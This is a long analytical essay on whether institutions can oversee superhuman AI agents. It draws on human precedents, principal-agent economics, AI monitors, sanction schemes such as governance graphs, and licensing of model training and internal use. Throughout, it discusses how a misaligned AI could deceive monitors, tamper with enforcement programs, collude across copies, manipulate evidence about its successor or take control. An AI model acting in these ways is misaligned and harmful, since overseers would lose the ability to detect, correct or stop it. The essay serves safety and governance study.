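Courts check experts mainly by hearing rival experts, who can explain to a jury what the first one left out. This check failed in the English trial of Sally Clark in 1999. The paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million, and the jury convicted her of murdering her two baby sons. Meadow had taken the chance of one such death, about one in 8,500, and multiplied it by itself. This calculation is valid only if the deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home. The defence called no statistician to explain the error. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions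 in 2003, after it emerged that a pathologist had withheld test results that pointed to an infection.

A lay board's main power over an expert executive is dismissal, which works only if it lasts. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* recounts how OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire them and Altman. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

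Companies depend on the state for their legal existence and for courts that enforce their contracts, and their rivals have a reason to report them. Independent oil producers complained about Standard Oil for decades before the US Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. Oversight failed badly with the British East India Company, which began as a trading firm with a Crown charter, then acquired an army and the right to collect taxes, and ended up ruling much of India. Parliament passed several laws to restrain it but did not take over its government of India until 1858, a century after the company's decisive victory at Plassey.

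These agents usually escaped because they had support that their overseers didn't control, and seldom because they knew more. Powell was popular and had allies in Congress, Havenstein had his post for life, the East India Company had its own soldiers and revenue, and Altman had a workforce that would leave with him.

### What economists' models imply for AI

The economist Robin Hanson used this research to argue against Christiano's account of how people might gradually lose influence to AI. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* explains that agents with hidden knowledge can earn "agency rents", which are pay beyond what the principal would otherwise need to offer. Rents and failures get worse when an agent's actions are harder to see, when results depend more on luck, when no other agent could do the job, or when agents can easily coordinate. But economists have not found that smarter agents cause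 more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers and doubts that the child would be worse off with cleverer ones.

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong replied with examples of real child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at about ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists study agents under strong institutions that punish anyone who goes too far, so the modest rents they find are weak evidence about agents whom nobody can punish.

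A list of deposed children is weak evidence, since ministers and generals have deposed plenty of adults too. Comparing how often child and adult rulers were deposed would be more informative. A higher rate for children would suggest that a wider gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, and not just that power tempts people. But Armstrong's main point doesn't depend on that comparison. Hanson's argument assumes that somebody can enforce the agreement, and the dispute is about whether anyone could do that against a superhuman agent.

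In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economics and concluded that it supports neither side very much. Despite a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an imagined AI system designed to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Garrett replied that if the principal expects the system to capture carbon and overlooks another chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone, the principal could end up rewarding the system for causing that reaction. He suggested that economists give such cases little attention because the conclusion follows so immediately from the assumption.

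Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, as long as AI systems keep accumulating them. People would be richer, but their share of influence over the future would shrink. The worst harm would come later, if the systems used their influence in a conflict with people. Economists' models measure what an agent gains from a task, but not what it does with those gains.

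Carlier and Davidson expect that if people couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems, they would quickly notice and stop using them. That seems right for an agent that cheats openly, but it fails for one that complies for as long as people can still stop it, because its users would have no reason to give it up.

### Companies as superhuman agents

A large company is already better than any individual at most things that bring power. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument for extinction from AI. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they seek resources. The argument would therefore imply that corporations will destroy humanity or take away its control of the future. Corporations do cause serious problems, but people mostly keep these under control.

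Grace also doubts that individual intelligence is what gives people power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because they can draw on other people's inventions and institutions. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann on its staff, the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years. An AI system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would likewise depend on what society let it use, such as money, legal rights and positions of trust.

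Defenders of the extinction argument can reply that corporations are different because they consist of people, aren't smart enough, or don't pursue their goals coherently. Grace accepts that these may be good reasons but says the argument then has to include them. Each of these limits seems to apply less to AI as it improves. Employees who live beside a river can refuse to carry out a company's plan to poison it, or tell a reporter, but a company run by AI agents might have no such employees. Its departments would also have fewer conflicts if they all ran on the same model. And a large company today is slow and no wiser on a hard question than its best few people, whereas a superhuman agent would be faster and wiser than they are.

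The comparison is therefore most reassuring about AI systems that work inside ordinary companies with many human staff, and less reassuring as those staff leave. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

### Conquest and colonisation

Older institutions have sometimes collapsed within a few years of meeting a more capable opponent. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* discusses three examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and overthrew an empire of several million people in just over two years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Europeans when he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

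Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors' technology was better, but not hugely better, and attributes much of their success to experience and cunning. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies who resented Aztec rule. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI with few resources and a moderate advantage might also take over, perhaps by advising one group of people in its conflict with another.

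Critics of this account emphasise disease. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of Aztecs and Incas, and helped start an Inca civil war before Pizarro arrived. Until the late nineteenth century, Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases. Kokotajlo at first accepted that the lesson might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three long histories.

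The political scientist Jason Sharman is more sceptical of European superiority. According to the New York Journal of Books' review of his book *Empires of the Weak*, small European expeditions relied on local allies and often deferred to strong Asian and African rulers. StrategyPage adds that, apart from British India, Europeans built large land empires only in the Americas in this period. It argues that Sharman fails to explain the British India exception.

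Albuquerque is the best test of the disagreement, since Kokotajlo notes that neither plague nor civil war helped him. He won control of ports but not of the empires behind them. A modest advantage was apparently enough to seize the points trade had to pass through, while conquering whole societies also took an epidemic, a civil war or many local allies. For AI, the equivalents of those ports might be data centres and payment systems, which a legislature could protect without defending everything.

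These conquests differ from AI in that the Aztecs had never employed Cortés. The Spanish authorities had, but they also failed to control him. His expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. His overseers had legal authority and more soldiers, but they were far away, and he could offer those soldiers a share of the gold.

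### How far the human precedents carry over

Human overseers benefit from several conditions that nobody had to design. The agents they oversee share human needs, differ from one another, cannot copy themselves, act at human speed, are only somewhat more capable than their overseers, and can usually be replaced. Any of these conditions could be missing with AI agents.

Institutions can reward and punish generals because generals want pensions and the respect of colleagues, and fear prison. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) points out that shame and guilt also deter betrayal. People who share a culture can count on one another to feel these emotions, but AI systems may lack that common ground. The civil-military precedents also assume that both sides largely share the same goals. In Feaver's theory, officers and civilians generally both want the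 country to be safe and disagree about the means. A misaligned agent might not want the country to be safe. These differences don't settle whether designed rewards and sanctions could take the place of shared needs.

Death limits how long a human plotter can wait, and Havenstein's death ended a problem that the law could not. An AI model can last as long as someone keeps a copy. In practice, developers replace models within months, which gives a misaligned model a reason either to act early, while it is weaker, or to pass its aims on to its successor. Overseers should therefore worry about letting a model help train the next one.

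Diversity among officers protects states against coups. A colonel who plans one must approach other officers, who have their own loyalties and may inform on the plot. Copies of one model may all make the same choice, so they might not need to persuade each other to join a plot. Carlier and Davidson note that because AI systems are easy to copy, a principal could keep rents low by holding an auction among many otherwise identical agents. This works if each copy wants the contract for itself, but copies that share an aim don't care which of them wins, which could undo the advantage of competition.

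Copying also helps the overseer, because a developer can put a model through almost the same crisis a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, to see how often it disobeys. Truman could not do this with MacArthur, and no human institution on record has had as much evidence about an agent. The value of this evidence depends on whether the agent can tell a test from a real crisis.

Speed weakens every oversight mechanism that requires a meeting. MacArthur publicly disagreed with Truman for months before Truman dismissed him, and the war moved slowly enough that the delay was not fatal. An agent that can do weeks of work overnight doesn't leave that much time, so its overseers need to decide in advance what will trigger its removal and have the means to remove it without a debate.

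The gap in ability was also limited in the cases where oversight succeeded. MacArthur knew far more than Truman about fighting a war but was no better at politics, and the struggle over his job was political. Powell was very good at politics, and Clinton lost to him. Overseers have managed agents who were better at the task, but they have done badly against agents who were also better at the struggle for control. A superhuman agent, as defined here, is better at both. In the American cases, officers could also influence decisions without disobeying. The historian Richard Kohn, quoted by Blankshain, observes that the military can frame the options or predict nasty consequences until civilians choose what it prefers. An AI agent that drafts the options for a busy executive could do this every day.

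Institutions can do most to preserve the last condition, replacement. Truman had General Matthew Ridgway ready to take over from MacArthur, but OpenAI's directors had no replacement chief executive who could keep the staff from leaving. A firm that keeps an older model in working order, or staff who still know the job, can shut down a suspect agent and still operate the next day. A firm that has dismissed those people may have the right to switch the agent off but be unable to operate without it.

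### Could other AI systems hold a rogue one in check?

People might make up for some of what they lack by having AI systems watch one another, as rival experts do in court. In the best-known version of this argument, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. It might have ruled the world with them two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated, and other states are much stronger.

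Barak measures intelligence roughly by computing power and divides its uses into attack, defence and ordinary business. Greater intelligence strengthens both attackers and defenders, so he expects the present balance to last as long as defenders have far more intelligence than attackers, though the ratio needed for safety may change. He also expects difficulty to rise disproportionately with the size of an attack, so that killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. He agrees that we would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity.

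The argument therefore depends on no single system getting far ahead. According to Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a leader pulls away if it can double its ability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Training a successor now takes perhaps three to six months, so a developer only a few months ahead would complete very few rounds of self-improvement before its rivals caught up. Millidge tentatively expects that no leader will pull away. He thinks the argument also requires that defence be at least roughly as easy as attack and that enough of the other AI systems be aligned.

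Even if those conditions hold at first, they may not last. Millidge worries that an AI system that spends part of its effort on helping people will lose ground to one that spends all of it on its own growth. A more immediate problem is that a developer's newest model works inside the company before anyone else has one as capable, so the systems that might restrain it are either weaker models or copies of itself.

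The strongest reply to Barak is that misalignment may be correlated across systems. When he counts aligned and misaligned systems, he treats each one's alignment as independent, but developers train their models in similar ways on similar data, and some train new models on the output of old ones. If a training method gives one system bad aims, it may do the same to most of them. The AI Futures Project made this objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, and it applies equally to Barak.

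*The polarity problem*, a draft by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, considers a case in which each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. With 20 systems whose chances are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one is aligned, but the expected number of aligned systems is only two, and they would face 18 opponents. If all 20 systems came from one method that either works or fails, there would be a 90 per cent chance that none was aligned, the same as with a single system.

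AI monitors can also share a blind spot, like the inspectors who could not see one kind of crack. If five monitors each miss 10 per cent of attempted sabotage, and their errors are independent, all five will miss about one attempt in 100,000. Multiplying the error rates like this repeats Meadow's mistake if the monitors share a blind spot. If one attempt in 20 exploits that blind spot, all five will miss about 5,000 times as many.

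Monitors may also fail to report what they see, like the second agent that approved the misinformation strategy in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional scenario in which a monitor actively deceives its overseers. The American government orders two rival AI systems to test each other's alignment. The misaligned system has altered its own records and casts suspicion on the honest one, and the human experts can't settle which to believe. Meanwhile, the misaligned system forms an alliance with a misaligned Chinese system. The story is not evidence that this would happen, but it illustrates how oversight could fail when the overseers, unlike a court, have no way to check rival experts' claims for themselves.

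Barak's argument still supports using monitors from different developers, with different training data and methods, and measuring whether they miss the same planted faults. A weaker model that people have good reason to trust may be a better monitor than a far more capable one with the same origins as the agent being monitored. None of this guarantees that the monitors are independent, so an authority should assume they share some blind spots and keep a limit that doesn't depend on any monitor's judgement, such as withholding a password from the agent.

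### A licensing body that knows less than its applicants

The authority in the imagined law would know less than the developers it licenses. The precedents suggest that this is an ordinary difficulty in overseeing companies, because their directors and engineers are people whom penalties and norms can influence. The authority doesn't need to match their knowledge if others who have it benefit from sharing it. A rival developer could submit evidence against an application, as the oil producers did against Standard Oil, and an engineer protected from dismissal could do the same. Rivals will exaggerate, so the authority should investigate their claims before relying on them.

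Central banks are manageable because everyone can see the inflation rate. An authority overseeing AI models would have no comparable published number for whether a model has the aims its developer intended. Better assurance methods would have to supply something closer to such a number, and until they do, the authority's ignorance is another reason to make refusal the default.

Feaver's work suggests that developers will watch what happens to the first popular company that breaks the rules. If the authority overseeing them backs down, inspecting the others closely may achieve little. To enforce the rules anyway, the authority would need support from the rest of the government and funding that neither the industry nor an annoyed minister could cut off. A developer whose model the defence ministry wants will take its case there, much as military officers turn to the friendlier branch of government.

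The authority must also be able to uphold its refusal despite the reaction, which OpenAI's board failed to do. Withdrawing a licence from a model that runs hospital records would cause an outcry on the first day. As a condition of the licence, the authority could require important customers to keep a tested replacement, and it could rehearse the switch.

The human record gives much less reason to think that the authority could manage a superhuman agent by understanding it better. Its most useful lesson about the agent is that oversight failed when the agent had acquired support of its own. Licence conditions could forbid a model to hold money, run on computers outside the developer's control or help train its successor. An inspector can check such conditions without knowing the model's goals, although a capable agent might hide a breach. The conditions need to be in force before the agent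 has customers and officials who will argue on its behalf.

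## Can rules and sanctions for AI agents make compliance pay?

A fine can stop a company from polluting a river even if its directors care about money and not the river. Several groups of researchers want to govern AI agents in the same way, by changing the agents' incentives rather than their goals. If this worked on misaligned agents, overseers would have some protection even where technical alignment had failed.

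The boldest version is *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), which starts from three theses about agents. The first is that training can leave a model with goals of its own. In one experiment the paper cites, agents learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ran skilfully to the end and ignored the coin. The second thesis is that a capable agent under pressure will treat its safety principles as optional if they get in the way of its goal. The third is that agents that behave well alone can drift into harmful cooperation, as in the failures between agents described earlier. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that agents need institutions around them as well as training and instructions.

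### The governance graph

Pierucci and colleagues borrow the distinction between norms and rules from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A norm states who must do what, and when. A rule adds an "or else", meaning a sanction for breaking it. By this definition, a ban written into an agent's instructions is only a norm. AI systems may lack the guilt and concern for reputation that lead people to follow norms, so the proposal depends entirely on sanctions.

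Its central device is a governance graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a standing an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and determines what the agent may do. Each arrow is a move from one standing to another, and specifies the evidence that triggers the move and the penalty that follows. Some arrows lead back to good standing after a period of good behaviour.

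A public document called the manifest sets all this out in advance. One program, the Oracle, compares the agents' recorded actions and messages with the manifest. Another, the Controller, imposes penalties, but only those the manifest lists. Every step goes into a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, so an auditor can check each penalty against its evidence.

The simplest graph has two standings, active and suspended, so a small pricing mistake would bring the same penalty as a cartel. Pierucci and colleagues also expect that an aggressive agent might tolerate occasional suspensions rather than comply. More standings allow more proportionate penalties but make the system harder to understand and adjust.

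An agent does better by obeying a rule if the institution always takes away more than the agent would gain by breaking it. Pierucci and colleagues infer that agents may keep "arbitrary internal goals, including deception preferences" and still comply. They also think the approach makes large groups easier to check, because an overseer has to verify the graph only once, even though 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs that might behave badly together.

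That verification includes confirming that the penalty exceeds the gain, and whether it does depends on what the agent wants. A $10,000 penalty is severe for an agent that wants money but trivial for one that wants to avoid being retrained. The proposal therefore removes less of the alignment problem than it appears to, because an overseer who doesn't need to give the agent good goals still needs to know roughly what its goals are.

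### An experiment with price collusion

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, using a simulated Cournot market. In this standard economic model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Competing firms produce more, and charge less, than a monopolist would. If there are several products, the firms can earn more by dividing them up so that each firm makes only one.

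The experiment had two firms and two products, with each firm able to make one product more cheaply than its rival. In 2024, Lin and colleagues had found that language models running such firms soon divided the market without being told to and without being able to communicate. In Lin's version, the price of a product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms produced, and each unit cost one firm $40 to make and the other $50. If the firms competed, the price would be about $63 and each would earn about $1,444 per round. If each acted as the monopolist of its cheaper product, the price would be $70 and each would earn $1,800, about $356 more.

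Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired each of three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with itself and with the other two. They ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions. In the first there were no rules against collusion, in the second each firm's instructions included a written ban, and in the third the firms operated under a governance graph. The graph's Oracle looked for signs of collusion, such as firms changing their output in step or specialising too much. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and as a last resort a suspension. Every round, each firm received a notice of its standing and how to improve it.

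| Result | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban made little difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. With Lin's prices and costs, this reduction can be expected from the incentives, because even the lowest fine would take $630 out of a profit of $1,800, well above the $356 gained by colluding.

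However, the experiment is limited evidence about misaligned agents. The researchers had told the agents to maximise profit, so they knew the agents' goal and could penalise them by deducting fines from profit. The score measured much the same things as the Oracle, concentration and specialisation, so the agents may partly have learned to satisfy the measure. Total profits did fall by 16 per cent, but the fines themselves caused some of that fall. The notices also advised firms to diversify, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalties from that of the advice.

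The graph also worked largely by correcting agents after they had broken the rules. Across the 90 runs there were 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs needed no enforcement. The first penalty typically took effect around the fifth round. A market can survive four rounds of high prices while the firms learn, but penalties that work only after the first few attempts cannot prevent a single catastrophic act unless those attempts fail harmlessly.

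### Do present models weigh penalties?

Sanctions can make compliance pay, but telling an agent about a weak sanction can make it less likely to comply. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers. The cheapest of these charged $5,200, while an uncertified supplier charged $2,800. When the instructions only stated the requirement, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34 per cent of the time. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, it again obeyed every time.

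The small fine was no larger than the saving, so the company would have lost nothing by breaking the rule even if an audit had been certain. Economists have seen a similar effect in people. When some daycare centres began to fine parents for arriving late, more parents arrived late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. A weak penalty can be worse than none if it replaces the sense of obligation to follow a rule with a price for breaking it.

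Other models, including Qwen 3.5 Flash, obeyed the firmly worded rule with or without the small fine. But when Okamoto and colleagues worded the rule more neutrally, kept the small fine and had an employee plead an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time. The individual percentages are rough because each combination had at most 25 trials. The company would have paid the fine, so the experiment shows how models weigh a penalty for their employer, not for themselves.

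Models also seem to need the incentives spelled out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose how honestly to report the factors behind a decision. When the instructions listed the expected payoff of each choice, the models nearly always chose the option with the highest one. When they had to work out the payoffs from the audit policy, they chose honesty much less often, even where it had the highest expected payoff. A superhuman agent would not need the payoffs listed. It would respond to the actual incentives, including any that the designers had created by mistake.

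### Many agents in one market

Pierucci and colleagues present their proposal as an answer to a call from Google DeepMind. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from many limited agents that trade and cooperate, rather than as a single system. For example, four agents might produce a financial report that none of them could write alone: one searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth hands out the work and assembles the result. Tomašev and colleagues call a network that reaches general ability in this way a "patchwork AGI".

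They would keep such agents in a controlled market, separated from the open internet and critical infrastructure. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would place a deposit with a third party, and lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for example, one group of agents began to accumulate computing power unusually fast.

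These incentives belong to the first of four layers of defence. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation. Tomašev and colleagues still want every agent to be individually aligned and easy to interrupt before it enters the market. This position is more modest than the claim that agents would comply whatever their goals, and it is safer because overseers would still have other protections if they set the penalties wrong.

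Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate transactions even if they cannot understand an agent's reasoning. That is plausible as long as no agent, or group of agents, can do much harm before the penalties take effect. But they also warn that a better coordinator could suddenly make the whole network far more capable. Penalties that had been large enough might then be too small, even if most of the agents had not changed.

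### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a forbidden act succeeds with probability *q*. Success is worth *V* to the agent, and failure costs it *S*. If obeying the rule is worth zero, the expected value of breaking it is *qV* − (1 − *q*)*S*. Compliance pays when this is zero or less, which means that

*S* ≥ *qV* / (1 − *q*).

If *V* is 100, the smallest sufficient penalties are:

| Agent's chance of success | Penalty needed |
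|---|---|
| 5% | About 5 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 95% | 1,900 |
| 99% | 9,900 |

When the chance of success rises from 50 to 95 per cent, the necessary penalty becomes 19 times as large. As *q* approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use a slightly stricter condition, in which the agent keeps its gain even when it is punished. With a 5 per cent chance of punishment, their condition requires a penalty of 2,000 instead of 1,900. Pierucci and colleagues make a simpler argument, in which they assume that punishment always follows. This is the easiest case for the institution and the least likely one for a superhuman agent.

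Real penalties are limited because overseers cannot take away more than the agent has. If the most they can take is worth *M* to the agent, compliance is worthwhile only while *q* is at most *M* / (*V* + *M*). With *V* at 100 and *M* at 400, the limit is 80 per cent. If an agent values control of the world at 10,000 and everything its overseers could take from it at 100, trying to take control is worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds about 1 per cent.

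The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses the same choice in more detail in an essay on when an AI system would have reason to seek power. Besides the chance of success and how bad failure would be, he considers how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do to gain power and how satisfied it is with the alternative. He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but may decide against it because she might go to prison, because she thinks stealing is wrong, or because she likes her job. Carlsmith points out that if a system could take over very easily, the consequences of failure would hardly matter to its decision. Its scruples would matter less too, since it could probably find a way to take over that didn't violate them.

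The alternative is to reward compliance. If obeying is worth *B* instead of zero, the necessary penalty falls to (*qV* − *B*) / (1 − *q*). At a 95 per cent chance of success, with *V* at 100, raising *B* from zero to 90 reduces the penalty from 1,900 to 100. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect misaligned systems and people to end up in strategic conflict, and propose giving AI systems legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, to make peace more attractive. This might satisfy an agent with modest aims, but for the agent that values control of the world at 10,000, a reward of 90 barely reduces the necessary penalty.

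The formula also treats each agent separately, as does the argument by Pierucci and colleagues, which considers one agent breaking the rules while the rest obey. But an agent might have a 5 per cent chance of success acting alone and a 95 per cent chance if all the agents act together. A penalty of 100 is then ample if each agent expects the others to obey, and far too small if each expects the others to join in. Either expectation would be self-fulfilling. Copies of one model are especially worrying because they may all make the same choice anyway.

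### What a copied agent can lose

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains why it is harder for a court to punish an AI agent than a person, who clearly bears the loss from a fine or prison sentence. If a court punishes a whole model, most of the punishment falls on "innocent" copies. If it punishes one copy, the next starts from scratch and may have learned nothing from the penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that nobody has settled how much a developer must change a sanctioned model before it counts as a new one with a clean record.

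Whether deleting a copy of an agent penalizes it depends on what the agent wants. Deletion is a severe penalty for an agent that cares about its own survival, but a weak one for an agent that wants a certain outcome in the world, if other copies continue to pursue that outcome. To deter the second kind of agent, a penalty would have to reduce what all the copies can do. If a model expects its developer to replace it in three months anyway, it would lose only those three months by being replaced immediately.

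Legal scholars have proposed attaching penalties to resources instead of to a particular copy of an agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would create "A-corps", companies that people own but AI agents run. An A-corp could hold money and computing power, which a court could seize. Almost any goal requires computing power, so the agents in charge would have reason to obey the law and to keep out agents with different goals. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, find a precedent in maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship when it cannot reach the owner.

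For sanctions to work, an agent needs something to lose, but whatever it owns may also help it escape control. Human overseers have often failed once the people they oversaw had money and supporters of their own. A deposit with a third party, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, is a reasonable compromise because the agent can lose it but cannot spend it. The overseers would also have to prevent the agent from earning money elsewhere instead. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) notes that if a market's boundaries were completely open, agents would in effect be taking part in the ordinary human economy, where exclusion from one market might do them little harm.

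### When success removes the punisher

An AI agent that takes control of the police, the courts or its own monitoring escapes every later penalty, whereas agents that collude in a market can still be caught and punished afterwards. Even a partly successful takeover attempt may weaken the institutions that would punish it enough to reduce the penalty for failure.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI might capture the systems that enforce the market's rules, and then disable them or use them as weapons. The same could happen to the Oracle and the Controller, which are programs running on somebody's computers. A fine for tampering with the Controller does nothing if the tampering works. The enforcement system therefore needs protection that does not depend on penalties, such as separate hardware that the agents cannot access and people who can stop the whole market by hand.

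Penalties suit agents that do visible, repetitive work, want something their overseers can take away, and have little chance of overpowering the institution. Many purchasing and trading agents fit this description. A misaligned agent near human level might too, if its developer kept its permissions narrow enough to make *q* small. For a superhuman agent, *q* may be close to 1, its goals may be unknown, and it may gain far more from success than its overseers could offer or withhold.

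### Adding sanctions to the licensing law

The imagined law fines the developer, not the agent, and no company can pay more than it owns, so a fine could not cover the damage from a catastrophe. To influence agents directly, the legislature could require anyone who runs large groups of them in a market to use an independent monitor, graduated penalties and deposits. The law should also require some audits that do not depend on what the agents report. In simulations in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, agents that chose whatever benefited them most hid information when auditing depended on their reports. Setting a 10 per cent minimum for auditing that did not depend on the reports made honesty the best choice in 98.4 per cent of cases.

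Before accepting such a scheme as a condition of a licence, the authority could ask the auditor to estimate *q*. A skilled team would try to make the agents achieve a forbidden result in a copy of the market. If the team succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the penalty would need to be at least 43 per cent of what the agent stood to gain, which might be feasible. If it succeeded in 95, the penalty would have to be 19 times the gain, so the authority should insist on narrower permissions or refuse the licence. A superhuman agent would probably do better than the team, so even a low success rate would not justify relying on penalties.

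## Who decides whether a model is trained, used internally or released?

Penalties deter an agent only while it expects to lose by breaking the rules, and nobody could count on that with a superhuman agent. The people who would build it are easier to influence, and a decision not to train it would only have to restrain them. Once the model is trained, using it internally and then releasing it each give it more access, so the safeguards need to be stronger at each step.

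Developers already use existing models to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next one. An agent can't resist its own creation, but its predecessor might tamper with the evidence about whether to train it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence in a risk assessment. The decision whether to train a model is therefore safest if people make it while existing models are still too weak to interfere.

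### From the first training run to withdrawal

A company's executives decide whether to start training a model. Money, chips and electricity limit them, but few if any governments make them ask permission. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. The notice can come before training ends, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. If approval to start training were the only check, an authority would have to judge a model before anyone could test it. The check would also miss dangerous models that needed less computing power than expected, and later improvements to a model the authority had already approved.

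Large training runs last weeks or months, and developers save copies of the model along the way that they can test. Managers can stop the run at any of these points, although by then they have spent much of the money. Stopping a run halfway is riskier than never starting it, because models now practise tasks with real tools during training, and can do harm before anyone has decided to use them. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI was still testing.

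The company also decides whether to **use the model internally**. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on a risk assessment and the resulting plans, then inform the board. The board must approve in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already about as dangerous. A sound decision at this stage would keep a misaligned model away from the company's code and the training of its successor, but it would not prevent harm during the model's own training or later misuse by customers.

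Most laws apply when a model is released. The evidence is also best at that point, because the model exists and outsiders can test it. But the company may already have been using it internally for months.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers by switching it off, and governments can sometimes force it to do so. In mid-2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research prototype after the Hugging Face attack. Withdrawal works well if the first harm is survivable and the developer controls every copy. It would be very weak as the only check against an agent that plans to copy itself.

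### Why a rule on release misses internal use

The imagined licensing law would let a developer use a new model internally as soon as training ends. It might even encourage this. If release requires a three-month audit and internal use requires nothing, the developer has a strong reason to spend those months using the model to build a better one.

A misaligned agent is probably more dangerous when its developer uses it internally than when customers use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that known or context-dependent misalignment in the company's models is less likely to cause catastrophic harm through external use than through internal use. Customers can give an agent money and tools, but only the developer can let it edit the software that monitors it.

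In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

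OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that had downsides, and had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither company denied in its reply that the stronger models existed. The article's sources were anonymous and may have been more worried than their colleagues, so it is better evidence of the debate than of how dangerous the models are.

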